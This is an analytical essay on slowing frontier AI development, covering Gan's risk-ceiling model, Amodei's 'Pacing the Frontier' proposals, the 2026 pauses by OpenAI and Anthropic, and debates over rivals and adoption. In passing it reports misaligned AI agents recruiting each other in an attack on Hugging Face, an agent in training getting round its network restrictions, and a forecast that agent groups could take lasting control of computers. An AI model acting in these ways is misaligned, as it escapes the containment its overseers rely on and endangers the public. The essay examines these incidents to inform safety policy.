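Slower development can also give people time to fix dangers they already know about. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) asks how much delay that would take. His model covers a period in which AI goes from fully automating software engineering to outperforming the best human experts at nearly every intellectual task. A laboratory divides its computing power among customers, research on more capable models and safety research. A regulator wants to guarantee that the risk of catastrophe will stay below a monthly ceiling and that no new ability will arrive more than 12 months late, because a longer delay might let a rival take the lead.

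Gan takes his figures from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development and has published options for pacing it. As an example of a ceiling, the group gives a 1% risk of catastrophe per company per month. This limit is less strict than it sounds, because a company that stayed at the ceiling for 30 months would have about a 26% chance of causing a catastrophe.

Without safety research, the final model in Gan's main scenario would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows. Safety research must therefore halve the danger about 5.8 times. Each halving takes 2.9 months with all of the laboratory's computing power, so the work needs at least 17.2 months. Development takes 18 months at full speed and up to 30 with the permitted delay. Both promises can hold only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as Gan assumes.

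He then describes a plan that comes close to this minimum. The laboratory first puts all its computing power into safety research, then follows the development path it would have taken at full speed. Because its computing power quadruples each year, a laboratory that starts a year late can match its original research with an eighth of its computers instead of half, and use the rest for safety. Even with the lowest productivity at which this plan keeps both promises, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%. Customers lose 13% of the value of five years of service, including everything they would have received in the first two years.

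The 75% is a judgement from the AI Futures Project's worked example, and Gan says he has not estimated it from data. Nobody has measured how quickly safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe, so the fall to 8% is what would follow if his assumptions were right. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra, and says he checked all of its output himself.

His distinction between two kinds of danger is useful even without the numbers. The first comes from having a powerful model in the world and builds up every month, while the second comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows. During a pause, the second danger stops but the first continues. If developers work more slowly but learn nothing extra, they spend more months exposed to the first danger and still face all of the second.

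Safety research need not always slow development. In the companion paper, Gan compares taking computing power for safety research from capability research with taking it from customers. If customers give up services worth 11.5% of what they would otherwise receive during the period, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% in a less alarming scenario, without delaying any new abilities. Even a developer that says it cannot slow down could therefore do more safety research by taking computing power from customers.

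### The calls to pace the frontier

In March 2023 the non-profit Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories included Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman did not sign. According to the Indian Express article *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*, some AI ethics researchers, including Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, opposed the letter because it focused on hypothetical threats and ignored how people were already misusing AI.

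Amodei objected for a different reason, which he explains in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026). He thought nobody could say what developers would do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could hardly act on their own or deceive anyone, so studying them would have been like learning human psychology from bacteria. He thinks today's models provide plenty of evidence about what goes wrong, and that an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger.

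In terms of the two-year example, Amodei claims that q has risen, so research on existing models is now more likely to reveal what matters about later ones. The summer's incidents give him some support. Investigators learned from transcripts of the Hugging Face attack how agents recruit each other and what they were trying to achieve, which they could not have learned from any 2023 model. But findings do not always carry over to stronger models. When OpenAI trained detectors for machine-written text on small versions of GPT-2, they did worse on large ones, and today's transcripts could be a poor guide to agents that are better at hiding their intentions.

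Amodei changed his mind about timing because AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, and because the Hugging Face attack had shown him what a misaligned group of agents would try. He fears that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take lasting control of computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Neither he nor Cotra, who gave a similar warning, has published a calculation to support the forecast.

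Amodei's essay links to an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" and uses the same phrase for a three-step plan. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei admits that the second step raises legal difficulties and needs government support. Competition law generally stops rivals from agreeing to hold back their products.

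Altman promised to admit evaluators too, and Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the general direction. Governments were less receptive. The blogger Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI development.

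The second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), turns the idea into a proposal for legislation. Amodei still considers a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He wants companies to assess risks before they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, not just before they sell it. He also proposes a legal waiting period before a much more capable model may help build the next one. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that this period would last about 60 to 90 days and that a regulator could extend it. The waiting period is meant to keep people involved in a process that AI could otherwise run alone.

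Amodei considers two ways to slow AI development more generally. A government could limit the computing power that companies use for AI research, or it could block a model whose safeguards have not kept up with its abilities. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Amodei prefers the second because it gives companies a reason to make safer models. This argument is sound, since a block ends only when the developer meets the standard, while a fixed pause ends on schedule even if nobody has used it well. But a block requires a way to measure safety, and current tests often cannot do this, as Apollo Research found after three days with GPT-6 Astra.

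Some critics worry more about regulators than about AI models. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes the entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam, who complains that Amodei says nothing about how to control the officials who could shut a model down, and that established companies would write the rules to keep others out. The second complaint is weakened by the fact that Amodei's proposals would cover only companies at or near the frontier, but the first has been harder to answer since the secret export-control order of June.

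### What developers did with the time

The table lists the main delays of 2026 that concerned training or research. It leaves out finished models that companies withheld from the public.

| Delay | Length | Use of the time | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses training meant to prepare its latest models for release (August) | About two weeks | Stronger safeguards | Better refusals of hacking requests in GPT-6 Astra |
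| OpenAI pauses training, testing and other tool use by its most capable models (September) | Until OpenAI had confidence in new safeguards | More safeguards, after another agent reached the internet | No published figure apparent |
| Anthropic delays pre-training of its next model (November to January) | At least six weeks | Protection of the model's parameters, and alignment | None yet |
| Anthropic keeps new frontier models out of capability research (trial) | 14 days per model | Study of the new model | None yet |

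OpenAI's August pause has the best evidence behind it, since Astra refused far more requests for forbidden hacking help than its predecessor did. But the two models differ in many ways, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the pause. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Three weeks after that run restarted, an agent in training got round its network restrictions, so whatever OpenAI did in August had not solved the problem of keeping agents contained.

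The September pause was broader. OpenAI said it would resume training only once it was confident in its additional safeguards. That is a better condition than a fixed date, though outsiders can't check whether it has been met. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about seven weeks later, so the pause did not keep new models from customers for long.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Amodei's explanation of Anthropic's delay to pre-training, the first stage of training. Anthropic had decided that the next generation of models needed better alignment and security than it could then provide. Amodei states that no incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic will extend it if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

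Anthropic has described how it is using the pause. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company has moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and is moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* adds that it is setting up new computing systems that make a model's parameters harder to steal. According to Mynavi News, Anthropic is also reviewing its training tasks and text, while smaller research projects continue. These are sensible ways to reduce dangers the company already knows about, but only part of the work, such as closer monitoring, is likely to reveal new ones.

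Six weeks is a meaningful delay by the standards of the field. If models' time horizons double every 89 days, as METR estimated for models since 2024, a developer that starts six weeks late will have models with a time horizon about 28% shorter on any given date. But how much a week helps also depends on how fast the company moves for the rest of the year, and by METR's estimate Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, the company's safety staff have half as many weeks to study each new level of ability.

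The 14-day wait addresses this acceleration. For two weeks after Anthropic finishes training a model that advances the frontier, staff may not use it for research that makes later models more capable. They may use it for safety and security work once Anthropic has judged it safe for internal use. METR found that Anthropic had finished training three unreleased models between July and October, or roughly one every six weeks. At that pace, a 14-day wait would cover about a third of the time before the next model arrived, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would extend past that model's arrival. The effect would be smaller if only some of those models counted as advancing the frontier. One of the AI Futures Project's options is a much longer lag of nine months.

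Two weeks is enough to repeat the usual tests and read many transcripts. It is less than the 11 weeks that METR needed to investigate Anthropic, and far less than researchers would need to observe a slow effect on users or staff.

### Can anyone check a voluntary delay?

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* makes the sharpest case against Anthropic's announcement. Nobody outside the company saw the original date for pre-training or will see pre-training begin. Anthropic had already disclosed the delay as a risk to investors on 26 October, in the documents for its stock market listing. It kept releasing products, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. It also decides for itself which research counts as safety work during the 14-day wait.

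These are good reasons not to treat the announcement as proof of restraint, but the listing documents are evidence in Anthropic's favour. A false statement to investors could bring legal penalties, so the author accepts that the company probably did move something. Moving more than 100 people from building models to protecting them is also expensive and would be harder to fake than a date. By Johnson's account, Anthropic also paused the general release of some new frontier models until it could better detect misuse, and limited its own staff's use of another.

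Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day it announced the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The rise is weak evidence that investors didn't see the delay as a serious setback because, as Tech Trenches notes, a major index was adding the stock that day, which obliged some funds to buy it.

Outside evaluators could settle such disputes. Anthropic has brought in METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, with what it calls employee-like access. The blogger Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, praises the commitment but believes that evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI have received less access than it promised, partly because the companies want to protect their trade secrets. He also expects that a company could satisfy a legal duty to assess risks with a report written only for that purpose.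 Evaluators could answer the simplest questions, such as when a training run began and which models had worked on it, without seeing many secrets.

### Rivals and China

One objection to slowing down is that other developers will not. Anthropic, for example, finished training its first Claude chatbot in the summer of 2022 but held it back for more safety testing, partly to avoid starting a race. TIME's *Inside Anthropic, the AI Company* recounts that OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later and the race began anyway. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suspected that he had made the right decision but told the magazine that it was "not totally clear-cut". The delay probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars and gave the world at most three more months without a popular chatbot.

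Competitors were still releasing new models in November 2026. Freedom Bunker, a site that mostly republishes other people's articles, counts four new Gemini 4 models from Google between mid-October and 18 November. Amodei estimates that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones.

If Amodei is right, a six-week delay would use up at most about a quarter of the lead over China, which the United States can absorb. But six weeks is between 6% and 12% of the "extra year or two" that he hopes to spend on alignment and thinks would make a great difference. That extra time is as long as the whole lead or longer, so neither a single company nor American companies acting together could delay that long without losing the lead, unless China also slows down or loses ground for another reason.

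Supporters of pacing reply that a follower slows down when the leader stops, because it can no longer copy the leader's methods or train on its outputs. According to Gan, the AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if the frontier stood still. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* describes Amodei's proposals for protecting the lead, which include tighter limits on sales of advanced chips to China, better protection against theft, and action against companies that train their models on the outputs of American ones without permission. Zvi thinks the lead is larger than Amodei admits and that worry about China is not a strong reason to reject a pause.

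Measures such as tighter chip controls would help the United States slow AI development safely, but they also make agreement with China less likely. A government facing those controls has little reason to believe that a proposal for mutual restraint is about safety. The two countries have at least set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, which requires much less trust than an agreement to limit the pace of development.

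The objection is also stronger for some dangers than for others. If a developer finds that its own model deceives users, a delay protects those users even if every rival carries on. But when several companies are about to reach a dangerous ability, one company's delay mainly changes who reaches it first. Anthropic spent most of its six weeks on problems of the first kind, such as the security and alignment of its own models, so the delay has some value even without an agreement.

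### Promises that companies have loosened

In its original Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023, Anthropic promised not to train or release models beyond certain levels of ability until it had adequate safeguards. OpenAI and Google DeepMind later adopted similar policies. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The third version of Anthropic's policy, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped the promise to pause whenever safeguards were inadequate, so the company would no longer have to stop if it lacked a significant lead.

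Both changes weakened the promises in the situation people wanted them for. A company is most tempted to cut corners when a rival is close behind, and the new terms allow it to continue in that case.

*Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024) makes a respectable case for flexible safety promises. Because a mature understanding of AI risks could take decades of research, Karnofsky wants companies to treat their safety policies as they treat their products, adopting a rough version early, finding its faults in use and revising it. He also argues that a company that is never allowed to loosen a promise will avoid making ambitious ones. Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, suggests that critics look at how often companies revise their policies and whether they resolve the open questions they list.

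That test is too lenient, because a company could revise its policy every few months and make it weaker each time. A better test is what evidence prompted each change. A developer that found a safeguard useless would have good reason to stop requiring it, but the arrival of a competitor is not evidence about whether a model is dangerous.

In November, Anthropic delayed its next model even though, by Amodei's account, its American rivals were a few months away at most, so it seems to have done more than its weakened policy required. OpenAI likewise stopped work twice in two months. Companies can evidently pause under competitive pressure, at least for weeks and after a public scandal. But nobody can plan around a pause that depends on what a company's leaders decide at the time.

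### Does slow adoption already give enough time?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that the speed of development is the right thing to worry about. They distinguish inventing AI methods from building products and from adopting those products across the economy. Adoption is slow because people have to change how they work, and slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Factories needed about four decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to redesign their buildings and retrain their staff. If AI spreads similarly, society will have years to notice most harms and respond, however quickly laboratories produce new models.

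Some evidence from 2026 suggests that an AI ability shown in a test can take a long time to affect the world, and that some abilities may never do so. Naam's data from inside OpenAI and Google suggest that models improve more slowly at real work than at METR's tidy tasks. Attackers are known to have exploited hardly any of the catalogued software flaws that VulnCheck attributed to Anthropic.

However, the year's most serious incidents happened without any diffusion. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running inside one company's test, and most used a model that OpenAI never meant to release. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that this was an ordinary security failure with ordinary remedies, such as better isolation and an order to stop the test in June. That is largely true, but it does not support the argument that slow adoption gives people time, because the harm did not depend on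 any customer adopting anything.

AI companies also adopt their own products much faster than other businesses do. Freedom Bunker notes that Claude writes more than 80% of the code that goes into Anthropic's systems, and METR's researchers attribute much of the company's faster progress to AI. AI companies have few of the habits and regulations that slow adoption in a hospital or a bank. A dangerous fault in a model could therefore spread through an AI company's own research while other businesses were still learning to use an earlier version.

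Slow diffusion can also reduce safety, because repairs have to spread too. In October, most of the software flaws that Anthropic's partners had found were still unrepaired. A criminal needs only one working attack and one unpatched computer, so defenders have to install a repair nearly everywhere. When an ability helps attackers immediately but helps defenders only after years of patching, slow adoption prolongs the danger.

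For harms that depend on mass use, such as lost jobs or weaker reasoning among students, Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right that the pace of adoption matters more than the pace of development. Pausing the next model would do little to prevent these harms, since people would still be adopting the current one, but it would give researchers longer to study a product before its replacement arrived. A few people or a single company can cause harm through cyberattacks or agents that escape during training, so the time available to foresee these harms depends mostly on how fast developers choose to build new models.
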